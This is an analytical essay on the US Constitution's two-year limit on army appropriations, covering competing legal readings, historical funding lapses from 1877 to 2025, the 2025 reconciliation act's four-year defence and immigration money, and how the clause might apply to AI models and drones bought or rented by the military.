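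The Supreme Court's 1948 decision in *Lichter v. United States* makes Hoyt's position harder to defend. The Court upheld a law that let the government renegotiate contracts for war supplies and recover excessive profits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024), the Court treated Congress's authority to secure war materials as part of its power to raise and support armies, and called it "no less clear and sweeping" than the power to draft soldiers. The two-year limit applies to money for "that Use", which refers back to raising and supporting armies. If buying war supplies counts as supporting armies under Congress's power, it ought to count under the limit too. But the time limit was not at issue in *Lichter*, and a court could still read the power more broadly than the limit.

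Early practice also helps the broad reading, though less than Lawrence and Nevitt suggest. They report that early Congresses funded pay, clothing, cannon, ordnance and horses together in a single short-term law. The army's yearly funding law also kept the word "support" in its title. In U.S. Congress' *An Act Making appropriation for the support of the Army*, which covered the year ending in June 1902, the word described a law for "all branches of the military service", including $1,750 for the commanding general's incidental expenses.

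Congress's yearly vote on cannon may reflect ordinary budgeting rather than a belief that the two-year clause required it. Congress also funded much of the civil government by the year, though the Constitution set no time limit there. Lawrence and Nevitt say that the clause worked as designed until 1904. But Congress had already provided the fort money in Hoyt's case with no expiry date, so it had made at least one exception before he approved it.

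The broad reading is still the stronger account of the original meaning. Under that reading, "support" has its usual sense at the time and means the same thing in the grant of power as in the limit.

### The cost of including weapons

A modern defender of Hoyt would probably argue less from dictionaries and more from the consequences of abandoning his rule. Complex weapons take many years to build. A manufacturer has to invest in factories and trained workers before it delivers anything, and it will charge more if Congress might stop paying halfway through.

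How much the broad reading would restrict weapons buying depends on how Congress provides the money. If Congress votes the full price of a batch of aircraft at the start, the limit affects only how long the army has to sign the contract. Congress usually makes procurement money available for three years, so the army would have two years to sign instead of three. That would be inconvenient, but it would not end weapons buying, as Hoyt feared it would.

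Congress can also spread the money over the life of a long contract, which gives later Congresses more control and the manufacturer more risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025) describes defence contracts that already work this way, each covering two to five years of purchases. By law, the government must cancel or terminate a multi-year contract if the money for a later year is unavailable. The manufacturer can then receive cancellation costs, which may come from the contract's original funding or from uncommitted procurement money.

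Lawrence and Nevitt estimate that reviving the broad reading would cost at most about $20.3 billion a year, or 2.4 per cent of defence spending. They expect contractors to add a "disappropriation premium" to their bids, to cover the risk that a later Congress refuses the money. They estimated its size from programmes elsewhere in government that run on two-year contracts, or on long contracts that need new money every two years. The comparison is reasonable, but a supplier to a civilian programme can often sell to somebody else. The builder of a fighter aircraft has few other customers, so it might demand a larger premium.

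Lawrence and Nevitt's figure of $20.3 billion looks, on rough arithmetic, more like an upper bound than a forecast. By their count, about 17 per cent of defence funding ran past two years before Congress passed a large four-year package in 2025. If the whole $20.3 billion fell on that funding, the cost of that share would rise by about 14 per cent. The Congressional Research Service puts the savings from multi-year and similar contracts at "a few or several percent". The comparison is inexact, because a saving on a contract that Congress has approved is not the same as a charge for the risk of losing it. Lawrence and Nevitt also hope that closer supervision would recover some of the money by reducing waste, which may happen but is much harder to predict.

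Most of the premium would pay for a new Congress's power to stop the work, which Congress wants under the founders' theory. Contractors face no risk from a change of Congress only if the new Congress has lost that power.

The best argument for keeping Hoyt's reading may be that Congress and the executive branch have relied on it for more than a century. A ruling against it would cast doubt on a great deal of money that Congress appropriated in good faith. Lawrence and Nevitt reply that long practice should count for less here than elsewhere in constitutional law, because the clause protects future Congresses, and no Congress can give away its successors' power. This is a good answer in principle, but judges who accepted it would still have to decide what to do about the contracts already signed.

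Few people in the field seem to expect such a ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Flashback On The Two-Year Clause* recalls a law firm partner who had built a practice on military contracts and told a law student that the Constitution had nothing to do with that work. The student then read the clause aloud to the partner.

### Fuel, repairs and the edge of the narrow reading

Lawyers who describe Hoyt's reading disagree about how much spending it leaves under the limit. Lawrence and Nevitt say it leaves essentially only military pay, and they list fuel among the exemptions. GAO concluded in 1973 that the limit would still cover operation and maintenance as well as personnel, and Levy and McNellis follow GAO.

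Hoyt's words give some support to Lawrence and Nevitt. He said Congress could fund military stores and supplies for more than two years, and these would seem to include fuel. But an army also spends its operation and maintenance money on training and everyday services, which look much more like upkeep than weapons. GAO may have put the whole account under the limit because, unlike Hoyt, it was thinking in terms of budget categories. It didn't need to be more precise, because Congress voted this money one year at a time, which satisfied the limit on any reading.

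The table below compares the three readings for the army and the Air Force. The periods are those usual today, but Congress can set different ones in a particular law. "Exempt" means the two-year limit does not apply. The last column is an inference, because none of the official opinions deals with software or autonomous weapons.

| Account | Usual period of availability | Only pay is limited | GAO's 1973 reading | Broad reading | AI purchases that would probably fall here |
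|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 1 year | Limited; complies | Limited; complies | Limited; complies | Pay of soldiers who supervise machines |
| Operation and maintenance | 1 year | Exempt | Limited; complies | Limited; complies | Software subscriptions, rented computing, electricity, repairs |
| Research | 2 years | Exempt | Exempt | Limited; complies | Designing drones; developing and testing military AI models |
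| Procurement | 3 years | Exempt | Exempt | Limited; too long | Finished drones, servers, some permanent software licences |
| Construction | 5 years | Exempt | Exempt | Limited; too long | Data centres and drone bases |

When applied to current practice, the readings give different results only for procurement and construction. They also disagree about operation and maintenance, which would start to matter if Congress funded fuel and repairs for four years, as it did with some operating money in the 2025 package. That would violate the limit on GAO's reading but not on the pay-only reading.

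The broad reading is hardest to defend for construction. Lawrence and Nevitt would apply the limit to it, but Hoyt could point to a separate clause of the Constitution about land for forts and arsenals. A court might reasonably agree with Hoyt that the limit doesn't cover buildings but still apply it to guns.

### Buying an AI force or renting one

The table implies that the two-year limit could apply when an army rents a capability but not when it buys one. Suppose the army pays a company each month to run an AI model on the company's computers, and uses the model to direct a thousand drones. This looks like a service, which the army would normally buy with operation and maintenance money. On GAO's reading, Congress could not fund it for more than two years at a time. If the army instead bought the servers and a permanent copy of the model, it could direct the drones just as well, but the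 purchase would look like procurement and fall outside the limit.

An administration that wanted to avoid a future vote would therefore have a reason to buy. The broad reading removes most of this advantage because it limits the money for both arrangements. Under that reading, the army could still keep the servers after the two years ended.

The clause limits money by its use, whatever the budget account is called, so Congress could not avoid the limit by moving soldiers' pay into the procurement account. A court would have to decide what a payment is for, which is difficult with AI models. A model that plans supply routes does work the army once paid an officer to do. Buying a permanent licence for it might count as equipping the army, as buying a truck would, or as a new way of supporting the army's staff.

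Armed drones raise a deeper problem for Hoyt's distinction between raising an army and equipping one that already exists. The distinction makes sense when the army consists of people, who exist separately from their guns. If autonomous machines do the fighting, buying them may be the only step that creates the force, and a lawyer could argue that this purchase "raises" an army even in Hoyt's strict sense. The government would answer that drones are plainly among the means an army uses in military operations, and that human officers still command them. This answer becomes less convincing as those officers have fewer soldiers to lead, but Hoyt's opinion does not specify when buying machines would count as raising an army.

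### Which forces count as armies?

The Constitution does not define "armies". Executive branch lawyers accept that the word includes the Air Force, as Lawrence and colleagues note. Clark's opinion fits this view, since he would not have needed Hoyt's distinction between support and equipment if the clause did not cover the Air Force. Lawrence and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the clause covers the Space Force or the Defense Department as a whole. Navy funding has no time limit, so on a literal reading the limit could apply to a drone if the army bought it but not if the navy did.

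Levy and McNellis think the clause should also cover some civilian agencies, because Congress could otherwise avoid it by giving an army another name. Under their test, the clause would cover a force that is permanent, under central control, and able to use continuous coercive power at the executive's command. They conclude that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection both meet this test. Both agencies are armed and salaried, and both operate nationwide all year. In 1789, by contrast, federal law enforcement consisted mainly of marshals attached to particular courts, with no national organization.

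The objection is that the framers wrote about armies, and an agency that arrests people under civil law is not an army. Levy and McNellis admit that their reasoning could also extend to the FBI, which would require reading "armies" broadly. They add that this would change little in practice, because Congress already funds nearly all of the FBI's staff and operations one year at a time.

A test based on what a force can do would apply easily to autonomous machines. Lawrence and Nevitt take a similar approach, but they suggest that founding-era usage covered any organized body of "armed men" under federal command used for coercion. Read literally, that description would exclude a force with no men. They surely don't intend this, since they cite the decline of human soldiers as a reason to revive the clause, but a government lawyer could use the phrase against them.

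### Who could bring a case?

The Supreme Court's most important recent discussion of the clause came in the 2024 consumer-finance case. That case concerned a financial regulator, so the Court did not have to decide what "support" includes or which forces are armies. Two months later, the Congressional Research Service reported that the Court had still not addressed the executive branch's narrow reading.

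The Court may not address this question for a long time. A person who sues in federal court must usually show a concrete injury, and disliking how Congress spends tax money is not enough. The lenders in the consumer-finance case could sue because the agency regulated them, but the army does not regulate anybody by buying a drone. The Court has also refused to let soldiers sue to set aside military decisions, as Justia explains. More generally, *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, observes that appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review.

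Lawrence and Nevitt doubt that a single major ruling will revive the clause, and look for less direct ways to revive it. One involves the Judgment Fund, a permanent and unlimited appropriation that Congress created in 1956 to pay people who win cases against the government. If the government cancels a defence contract and the contractor wins damages, the money may come from this fund. Lawrence and Nevitt argue that such a payment could violate the clause when the contract was for the army's support. A court might then have to decide whether weapons count as support. But the contractor wants to be paid, so somebody else would have to raise the objection.

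Environmental groups might also be able to sue, because they had some success challenging the diversion of appropriated money during Donald Trump's first term. People who live near a new drone base could at least point to an injury of their own. In cases about large ICE deployments, a judge could also interpret the agency's powers narrowly to avoid deciding whether it had become an army. That would limit the deployment but leave the meaning of the clause open.

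Lawrence and Nevitt also suggest that a president who inherited four-year funding for a deployment could cite the clause as a reason not to spend it. This would help only if the president wanted less military power than Congress had provided, and the founders worried about the opposite.

Levy and McNellis would rather have Congress enforce the limit itself. Under their proposed rule, any member could object to a provision that funded a covered force for more than two years, and the provision would drop out of the bill unless two thirds of the chamber voted to keep it. They concede that a simple majority of the House could still waive the rule, but only by a recorded vote. Their rule adopts GAO's reading and applies only to personnel and to operation and maintenance, so no member could use it to object to ten years of funding for armed drones.

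## What has happened when Congress withheld or delayed the army's money?

No court has used the two-year clause to stop army funding, so its effect depends on what happens when Congress lets the money run out. Joseph Story predicted in 1833 that an army would collapse if Congress stopped supplying it. Congress came closest to testing this in 1877, when it left the army without an appropriation for almost five months. The deadline came from Congress's practice of funding the army one year at a time, not from the two-year limit. But as Hamilton had described, the money expired and one chamber could block its renewal.

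### The unpaid army of 1877

After the Civil War, federal troops in the South protected Black voters and Republican state governments from the Ku Klux Klan and other violent white supremacists. Many white Southern Democrats saw this as military rule. By early 1877, Democrats controlled the House and Republicans the Senate.

G. Norman Lieber, the army's chief lawyer, described in *The Use of the Army in Aid of the Civil Power* how the House and Senate failed to agree on army funding for the year beginning on 1 July. The House passed a bill that would have shrunk the army and barred it from supporting any state government that Congress had not recognized. According to History News Network's *1877*, the House wanted to cut the army from about 25,000 men to 17,000, and then to 15,000. Senator Bayard, who sympathized with the House, said the real issue was how the government used the army, not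 its size. The Senate removed the restriction and kept the army as it was. The House rejected these changes, and Congress adjourned in March without passing a bill.

By the time the money ran out on 30 June, the army was already withdrawing its troops from Southern politics, which was much of what the House wanted. The withdrawal probably resulted more from the political bargain that had settled the disputed presidential election of 1876 in favour of the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes than from the fight over funding.

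Hayes did not bring Congress back until October, a delay History News Network attributes to political expediency. In his *Special Session Message* of 15 October, he explained that permanent laws created the army and fixed its pay, but the Treasury could not pay anyone without an appropriation. The country therefore had an army "authorized by law and entitled to be paid, but no funds available". Hayes treated the lapse as a reason to suspend the soldiers' pay and did not suggest disbanding the army.

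The army could still sign contracts for food, clothing and other basic needs, so enlisted men had supplies but no spending money. Officers had a harder time because they had to buy their own uniforms and other necessities. Many could not live on their savings, so they borrowed against their future pay at very high interest or relied on relatives and friends. The Louisiana National Bank lent to officers without interest, and the Occidental Hotel in San Francisco let officers passing through stay without a bill.

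The army was unusually busy while it went unpaid. Parts of six regiments spent four months chasing the Nez Perce, a Native American people, across Oregon, Idaho and Montana. In July a railway strike spread across the country, and the government sent soldiers to occupy rail yards in Chicago and St. Louis and to restore order in four other states. About 60,000 regular soldiers and militia took part. The House had refused the money partly because it objected to soldiers acting as policemen, but the army still did a great deal of police work during the lapse.

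Hayes asked Congress to fund 25,000 men immediately and debate the army's size later. He said it would be unjust to make unpaid soldiers wait for that debate to finish. House members also faced pressure from constituents, including Southerners, and the Texas delegation wanted more troops for the frontier.

The army's funding law passed on 21 November, 144 days after the old money expired. *Public Acts of the Forty-Fifth Congress of the United States* shows that the law provided $11.3 million for pay and covered the whole year from 1 July, so the soldiers could receive their back pay. It capped the army at 25,000 men and required enough cavalry to defend the Texas frontier. The House did not get the cut it wanted or its restriction on supporting state governments.

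This is strong evidence that an army does not disband as soon as its appropriation ends, but weaker evidence about what would happen if Congress refused permanently. The soldiers had a legal right to their pay, and banks would be unlikely to have lent to officers if they thought Congress would never provide it. A Congress determined to abolish the army might have got a different result, but no Congress has tried.

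### The riders of 1878 and 1879

The House had more success the next year with a rider, a condition attached to a funding bill. The rider, in the army's funding law of 18 June 1878, made it a crime to use soldiers to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allowed it. It specifically barred using them as a posse comitatus, a group that a sheriff or marshal calls on for help. Offenders faced up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The rider also barred spending any money from the funding law on such a use of troops.

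Representative Hewitt of New York told the House that it had won the same protection against a standing army that the English Commons had struggled two hundred years to secure. He was exaggerating, because the Senate had added the exception for powers that the president gets directly from the Constitution, which Congress could not take away. But the ban, which Congress passed as part of a one-year funding bill, was permanent and remains law as the Posse Comitatus Act.

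In early 1879, the law still allowed troops to keep the peace at polling places. The National Park Service's *The 1879 "Government Shutdown," Part I* describes how House Democrats attached riders to funding bills to keep soldiers away from the polls and stop federal marshals from overseeing elections. The Senate, which Republicans still controlled, rejected the riders, and Congress adjourned without passing $45 million in funding for the year beginning on 1 July.

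Hayes called the next Congress into session on 18 March. Democrats now controlled both chambers, and in late April they passed an army bill containing the rider. According to the Congressional Record, one section would have struck the words "or to keep the peace at the polls" from two statutes.

Hayes vetoed the bill. He warned that if this method worked, "a bare majority of the House will become the Government", according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The 1879 Rider Wars*. He vetoed five bills during the dispute, and the Democrats lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him on the election riders.

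In the end, the Democrats withheld only $600,000 of the $45 million, the part meant for the marshals, according to the National Park Service's *The 1879 "Government Shutdown," Part II* (2021). Hayes had defended the election laws and his veto. The dispute continued into 1880. The deputy marshals who guarded that year's elections worked without pay, as the soldiers had in 1877, and did not receive their back pay until August 1882.

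The Democrats could have refused to fund the army after 1 July 1879, as the House had done two years earlier, but they gave way. Their difficulty was that the president could veto any bill containing their rider. Either chamber alone can let army funding expire, but a condition on new funding must pass both chambers and then needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. If the veto stands, Congress must drop the condition or leave the soldiers unpaid.

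These riders also complicate the founders' belief that limiting an army protects liberty. The troops and marshals were protecting Black citizens trying to vote, and the Democrats wanted to remove them so that white Southerners could regain control. According to the National Park Service, African Americans steadily lost ground in the following years, even though Hayes had won most of the argument over the vetoes.

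### The bombing of Cambodia

The clearest case of Congress cutting off money to end a military action came in 1973. On 1 July, President Richard Nixon signed two funding laws that banned spending on American combat in North Vietnam, South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia after 15 August. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia* records that American bombing of Cambodia ended on 15 August.

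The ban applied to combat "in or over or from off the shores of" the four countries, so the military could not avoid it by bombing from ships or from bases elsewhere. It also covered money that Congress had already appropriated, which the Air Force might otherwise have used to keep bombing for some time. In October, another law extended the ban to future appropriations unless Congress specifically authorized the fighting.

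Congress kept funding US troops in Vietnam while Nixon brought them home, so a funding cutoff did not end the ground war. The number of troops fell from 539,000 in June 1969 to 21,500 in January 1973, and the last left by March under a ceasefire agreement. Nixon had privately promised South Vietnam's president "swift and severe retaliatory action" if the North broke the agreement, but after August 1973 he could not lawfully pay for it.

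Congress had tried weaker methods first. In January 1971 it repealed the resolution that had authorized the war, but American forces kept fighting for two more years. Congress has had no more success with the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law meant to limit a president's use of force without congressional approval. In *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (2007), the Congressional Research Service found no case in which Congress had used that law to force a withdrawal against a president's will. It judged funding cut-offs much more effective.

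But cut-offs are hard to pass. According to the same study, nearly all attempts to restrict the war in Indochina failed to pass both chambers, because the president fought them. One of the two laws of July 1973 passed by 278 votes to 124 in the House and 72 to 14 in the Senate, more than two thirds in each.

Congress has also paid for fighting that it would not endorse. On 28 April 1999, a resolution supporting the air campaign against Yugoslavia failed in the House on a 213 to 213 vote. Three weeks later, Congress approved billions of dollars for the operation.

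### How officials got around the Boland Amendment

In October 1984 Congress banned spending on the contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow the government of Nicaragua. The ban, known as the Boland Amendment, lasted for the 1985 fiscal year. It barred the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from supporting the rebels' military operations, even indirectly.

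President Ronald Reagan's staff at the National Security Council kept the contras supplied anyway. They raised money from foreign governments and private donors, and used profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Some of the president's defenders later argued that the ban did not apply to the council's staff. The resulting Iran-contra scandal led to investigations and criminal trials, but the contras had already received the help.

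The contras were not an American army, so this case provides little evidence about whether soldiers would keep serving without pay. It does show that officials can sometimes find money outside the Treasury. Reagan's staff asked donors for it, and James II had accepted money from the king of France. Hamilton's critics had worried instead about an army that seized its own supplies.

### Laws that keep the military running

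Congress has made a lapse in funding less dangerous to the military through the Feed and Forage Act, which lets the armed forces sign contracts for some supplies before Congress provides the money. The Congressional Research Service's *How Long Can the Defense Department Finance FY2008 Operations* traces this authority to well before the Civil War. An early version probably authorized the army's food contracts in 1877.

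The law covers clothing, food, animal feed, fuel, quarters, transportation and medical supplies, up to what the military needs for the current year. Officials have interpreted "transportation" to include flying bombing missions in Southeast Asia and buying spare parts. The law does not cover ammunition, new weapons or soldiers' pay, so it covers much of the cost of operating machines but not the largest cost of employing people.

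The Defense Department used the law for about $1.1 billion of commitments in 1968, when Congress was late with extra money for Vietnam, and for about $1.6 billion during the Gulf War in 1991. In 2007 a Pentagon spokesman said the law would provide only for the troops' survival, but the bombing missions suggest that it can pay for much more. In the 1970s Senator Abourezk proposed repealing the law because it weakened Congress's control of spending.

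The Defense Department interprets the law as letting it promise to pay suppliers but not pay them until Congress acts, so the suppliers have to be willing to wait. The department's *Financial Management Regulation* (2020) also restricts the law to emergencies and requires an official to certify in writing that one exists, though officials inside the department make that judgment.

The Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to commit money they do not have. Hayes quoted an early version of this rule in 1877. The modern act makes an exception for emergencies that threaten human life or property, which lets agencies keep some employees at work during a lapse in funding. Defense Department guidance goes further and keeps everyone on active duty in their normal jobs, including those whose work is not urgent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Armed Forces Compensation During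 a Lapse in Appropriations* (2025). They are not paid until Congress provides the money.

Members of the Coast Guard went unpaid during a 35-day funding lapse that began in December 2018. Their commandant said that, to the best of his knowledge, no American armed force had gone unpaid in a lapse before, but the army had in 1877. In 2013, just before a 16-day shutdown began, Congress passed a law to keep paying the armed forces. The law spared military families from missed paychecks, but it also removed the most visible effect of failing to fund the military.

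The military can also keep operating on leftover money and transfers between accounts. In November 2007 the House passed $50 billion for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan on condition that President George W. Bush begin withdrawing troops from Iraq. The bill stalled in the Senate, and Bush threatened to veto it. Meanwhile, the army was paying for the wars from its ordinary budget, which included $27.4 billion for operation and maintenance. The army was committing about $6.5 billion a month, so that money would last about four months.

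The Defense Department proposed moving another $4.1 billion to the army, enough for two or three more weeks. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the army could last about another month by using spare cash, slowing spending and delaying repairs. The Feed and Forage Act might have added another month if the department had used it as heavily as in 1968. Altogether, the army could probably have kept going for about half a year without new war money.

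Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the least bad option was to stop operations at all army bases by mid-February and send home 100,000 civilian employees and 100,000 contractors. The House had wanted to shorten the war, but the administration planned to make the first large cuts at home. In December Congress provided $70 billion without requiring a withdrawal.

### Paying the troops in 2025

The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days. This time Congress did not pass a law to pay the troops, so President Donald Trump ordered the Defense Department to find the money. The department paid them in mid-October with about $8 billion in unspent research and development funds, and drew on other defence funds at the end of the month. The government also accepted a private donation of $130 million towards military pay, or about $100 for each of the roughly 1.3 million people on active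 duty.

Critics objected to paying troops with research money because federal law lets agencies spend an appropriation only for the purposes Congress gave it, and Congress had not voted to spend this money on pay. This objection is stronger than one based on the two-year clause, since Congress had approved the funds recently and normally makes research money available for two years.

Lawrence and colleagues report that the budget analyst Bobby Kogan thinks Trump violated the two-year clause by accepting the donation. One argument for this view is that a permanent power to accept gifts and spend them on soldiers' pay amounts to permanent funding for an army, which the clause forbids. A defender could answer that a gift is not an appropriation, but then a president with rich enough friends could easily avoid the clause by using their gifts to pay an army that Congress had refused to fund. The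 2025 donation was far too small for that, but the legal argument does not depend on its size.

After a second lapse, Congress also used its power over funding to oppose a military campaign in 2026. Lawrence and colleagues wrote that August that Congress had recently refused to pass military funding in an effort to influence Trump's actions in Iran. They cite this as evidence that the power still matters, but do not claim that the refusal ended or limited the campaign.

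Congress had already funded the military for the year, so its refusal could affect only extra money or money for later years. In 1973, by contrast, Congress also banned the use of money it had already provided. If Congress only refuses new money, the military can keep fighting for as long as its existing funds and legal exceptions allow.

### Halting a force, steering it and forcing a debate

No lapse in funding has halted an American army. Soldiers have stayed on duty because they expected back pay, and the military has kept going on supplies, credit or leftover money. During the longest lapse, which came when the army was most dependent on a yearly vote, it still fought a campaign and helped contain a national strike.

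Congress has steered the military more successfully with specific bans. The 1878 rider put a lasting limit on the use of soldiers as police, and the 1973 laws stopped the bombing of Cambodia on a fixed date. Presidents signed both bans, and in 1973 the military obeyed. Such bans depend heavily on obedience, and Reagan administration officials evaded the Boland Amendment's limits on aid to the Contras.

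Hamilton expected the expiry of army money to let either chamber stop an army alone, but the successful bans needed both chambers and the president. Expiry may still have helped, because presidents need funding bills and will sometimes accept conditions to get them. One of the 1973 bans was in a stopgap law that Nixon signed on the first day of a new fiscal year, when he needed money to keep the government running.

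Expiring money has also forced Congress to debate the army, though not always in the way Hamilton hoped. In 1877 the House argued about the army's size and purpose, but once the soldiers were going unpaid, Hayes could use their hardship as a reason to postpone that argument. In 2007 members of Congress debated whether to leave Iraq, but also spent weeks disputing how long the army could last without more money.

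## How have long-term and automatic funding changed the check?

In July 2025 Congress gave the armed forces and the immigration agencies large sums that they can commit until 2029. A later House cannot cut off this money by declining to act. Congress still votes every year on most military spending, but a bill it considered in 2026 would let that funding continue without a vote.

### Four years of money in one law

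President Donald Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025. Congress had passed it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) puts the act's defence funding at $156.2 billion. The Defense Department can commit this money until 30 September 2029 and pay it out until the end of fiscal year 2034. The Service describes the period for committing it as five years because the money counts as fiscal year 2025 funding. But less than three months of that year remained when Trump signed, so the department had a little over four years to commit the money.

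Some commentators, including Levy and McNellis, put the defence money at $150 billion. They may be using the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that the defence provisions would add $149.5 billion to the deficit.

The largest sums went to shipbuilding ($29.2 billion), munitions ($25.4 billion) and air and missile defence ($24.4 billion). Congress also provided $16.0 billion to bring low-cost weapons into production. The shipbuilding money does not break the two-year limit, because the Constitution sets no such limit on navy funding, and Hoyt's opinion would exempt the weapons. But Levy and McNellis point out in Just Security that the act also includes several billion dollars for military personnel and operations, which would break the limit even on GAO's reading. Some of that money pays for military help with border security, drug enforcement and migrant detention.

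Congress also gave up some control over how the department spends the money. A yearly funding law normally comes with a document that ties each sum to a line in the budget, but the 2025 act had none. Several provisions fund the "development, production, and integration" of a weapon without dividing the money among the three. Earlier versions of the bill would have required the department to report its plans line by line. Congress dropped that requirement after the Senate's parliamentarian reportedly advised that parts of it broke the rules for reconciliation bills.

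Levy and McNellis put immigration enforcement funding at about $75 billion for ICE, $47 billion for a border wall and $18 billion for Customs and Border Protection to spend on hiring, facilities and surveillance. The secretary of homeland security can spend another $22 billion on any border enforcement purpose. All of this money is available for four fiscal years.

Lawrence and Nevitt estimate in Just Security that the act reduced the share of military funding that complies with the two-year clause from 83 to 68 per cent. They call this a rough figure, and it depends on their broad reading of the clause, which counts weapons and construction as support for an army. On GAO's reading, nearly all military funding would have complied before 2025.

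The size of the fall also depends on how one counts a four-year package. Lawrence and Nevitt's other figures imply total defence spending of about $850 billion a year. Adding the whole package to one such year gives a compliant share of about 70 per cent, close to their estimate, so they probably counted it all at once. Spreading the money evenly over four years would lower the share only to about 79 per cent. They also seem to include the shipbuilding money, which the clause does not limit. The act clearly weakened the practice of short-term funding, but probably by less than the drop of 15 percentage points suggests.

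### What the next House can stop

A new Congress takes office in January 2027. If most members of its House want to end the military's part in detaining immigrants, the House could refuse the army's yearly funding, but the detention could continue on money from 2025. Lawrence and Nevitt give the example of Fort Bliss, an army base where the government holds thousands of people and has funding to do so through September 2029.

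The table below shows which funds the new House could end by itself. The date for weapons assumes the usual three-year period.

| Money | Last date for new commitments | Can the House end it by refusing to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Military pay and operations for fiscal 2027 | 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends it | Yes, when the law then in force runs out |
| Weapons money from fiscal 2026 | 30 September 2028 | No |
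| Defence money from the 2025 act | 30 September 2029 | No |
| Immigration money from the 2025 act | 2029 | No |
| Any new reconciliation money | Not yet law | Yes |

To cancel money in the rows marked "No", the House would need the Senate to pass a repeal too. The president could veto the repeal, and 34 senators would be enough to uphold the veto. The House could also refuse to pass the yearly funding bill unless the president accepted the repeal as part of it, but that would threaten the whole military's pay to stop one operation. Congress used a similar tactic in 1973, when it banned the use of existing funds to bomb Cambodia.

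The outgoing Congress can also limit what the new House decides about ordinary funding. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in September 2026 that Congress had chosen to fund the Pentagon only until 11 December, and that the acting comptroller expected final decisions in the new calendar year. If the decisions do come that late, the new House will have a say over the year's operating money soon after it meets. If the old Congress passes a full-year law before it leaves, the money will last until 1 October 2027, almost nine months into the new House's term.

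The House elected in 2026 will not get to vote on renewing the 2025 money, because its term ends in January 2029 and the money lasts until September 2029. Under a strict two-year limit, the money would have expired in July 2027, six months after the new members took their seats.

Even a repeal would recover only the money the government had not yet committed. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* reports that the military had committed just half of its 2025 money almost a year after Congress provided it, leaving roughly $78 billion uncommitted in the middle of 2026. An administration that expected a repeal would have a reason to sign contracts faster.

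Reconciliation money has one disadvantage for a president who wants a permanent force. As the Senate committee notes, the stopgap laws that extend yearly funding do not extend reconciliation money. If ICE hires thousands of agents with its four-year money, it will need other funds to pay them when that money runs out. Congress could refuse to provide those funds, but it would then have to dismiss a large armed workforce, which is the problem the Federal Farmer saw in long enlistments.

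### Can a civilian agency be an army?

If the two-year clause covers ICE and Customs and Border Protection, as Levy and McNellis argue, the four-year funding for both agencies is unconstitutional. They argue in part that the founders' exceptions show the limit's purpose. The founders exempted the navy, which could not easily occupy a town, and the state militias, which were local and served for short periods. ICE and Customs and Border Protection arrest and detain people across the country every day. Levy and McNellis add that the agents have become more military in their training and equipment, that courts rarely hold them liable, and that military law does not apply to them.

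The Constitution's text supports the objection that an agency enforcing civil law is not an army. A separate clause lets Congress call out the militia "to execute the Laws of the Union", so the framers considered using armed men to enforce the law, but they put the two-year funding limit only on armies. Levy and McNellis reply that the framers had no reason to mention a national police force because none existed.

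Their reply explains the omission, but it doesn't show that the word "Armies" covers a police force. Their argument would be strongest if Congress had moved a military job to a civilian agency to escape the limit. But in 2025 Congress mostly gave existing civilian agencies much more of the work they already did. A court could accept that this funding creates the danger the founders feared and still conclude that the clause does not apply to it.

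Levy and McNellis's proposed rule against long-term funding would let Congress avoid this dispute. Each chamber would list the covered agencies in its own rules. When a member raised a point of order (a formal objection), the presiding officer would only have to check the list and the length of the funding, without interpreting the Constitution. Members who disliked four-year funding for ICE would not have to defeat a huge package to stop it. Levy and McNellis also expect the threat of an objection to make bill drafters more careful.

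The new House could adopt such a rule in January 2027 without asking the Senate or the president, which is an advantage over a repeal. But the rule would apply only to future bills and leave the 2025 money in place. It would also cover only personnel and operations, so it would not have blocked the border wall or most of the defence package.

A Senate majority could get around the rule's two-thirds requirement by overturning the presiding officer's ruling, as both parties have done to confirm nominees. The rule would probably work better against long-term funding that few members had noticed than against funding that a majority badly wanted.

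### Funding that renews itself

The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026 would go further than four-year funding. Lawrence and colleagues explain that this bipartisan bill from Senators James Lankford and Maggie Hassan would automatically provide "such sums as may be necessary" to continue an agency's existing programmes whenever its funding lapsed. This funding would renew every 14 days until Congress passed a full funding law. In the meantime, members could not take a recess, travel or consider other legislation.

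There is a good case for such a bill. Shutdowns send civil servants home without pay, delay payments to contractors and unsettle markets. They leave soldiers unsure of their wages, and in the 2025 shutdown Trump paid soldiers with research money. Automatic funding would remove that excuse for using money for purposes Congress had not approved. Supporters could add that no lapse in funding has halted an American army, so Congress would be giving up a threat it has never carried out.

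But the threat matters even if Congress never carries it out, because presidents accept conditions to avoid a lapse. Suppose the House wants to cut the army by a third and the president wants to keep its current size. Today the army's money runs out unless they agree. Under automatic funding, the president could veto the smaller budget and the army would stay the same size. The bill would put pressure on members of Congress, who could not go home, but very little on a president who liked the existing arrangement.

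Lawyers argued about the same idea in the mid-1980s, after several shutdowns under President Reagan. The House Rules Committee asked GAO whether Congress could create automatic funding. Reagan's budget office warned that applying it to the Defense Department might conflict with the two-year clause. GAO disagreed, arguing that each automatic renewal would create a new appropriation when it took effect, so no single appropriation would last longer than two years, even if the renewals continued for decades. Congress did not adopt automatic funding at the time and instead passed a law that set up automatic spending cuts.

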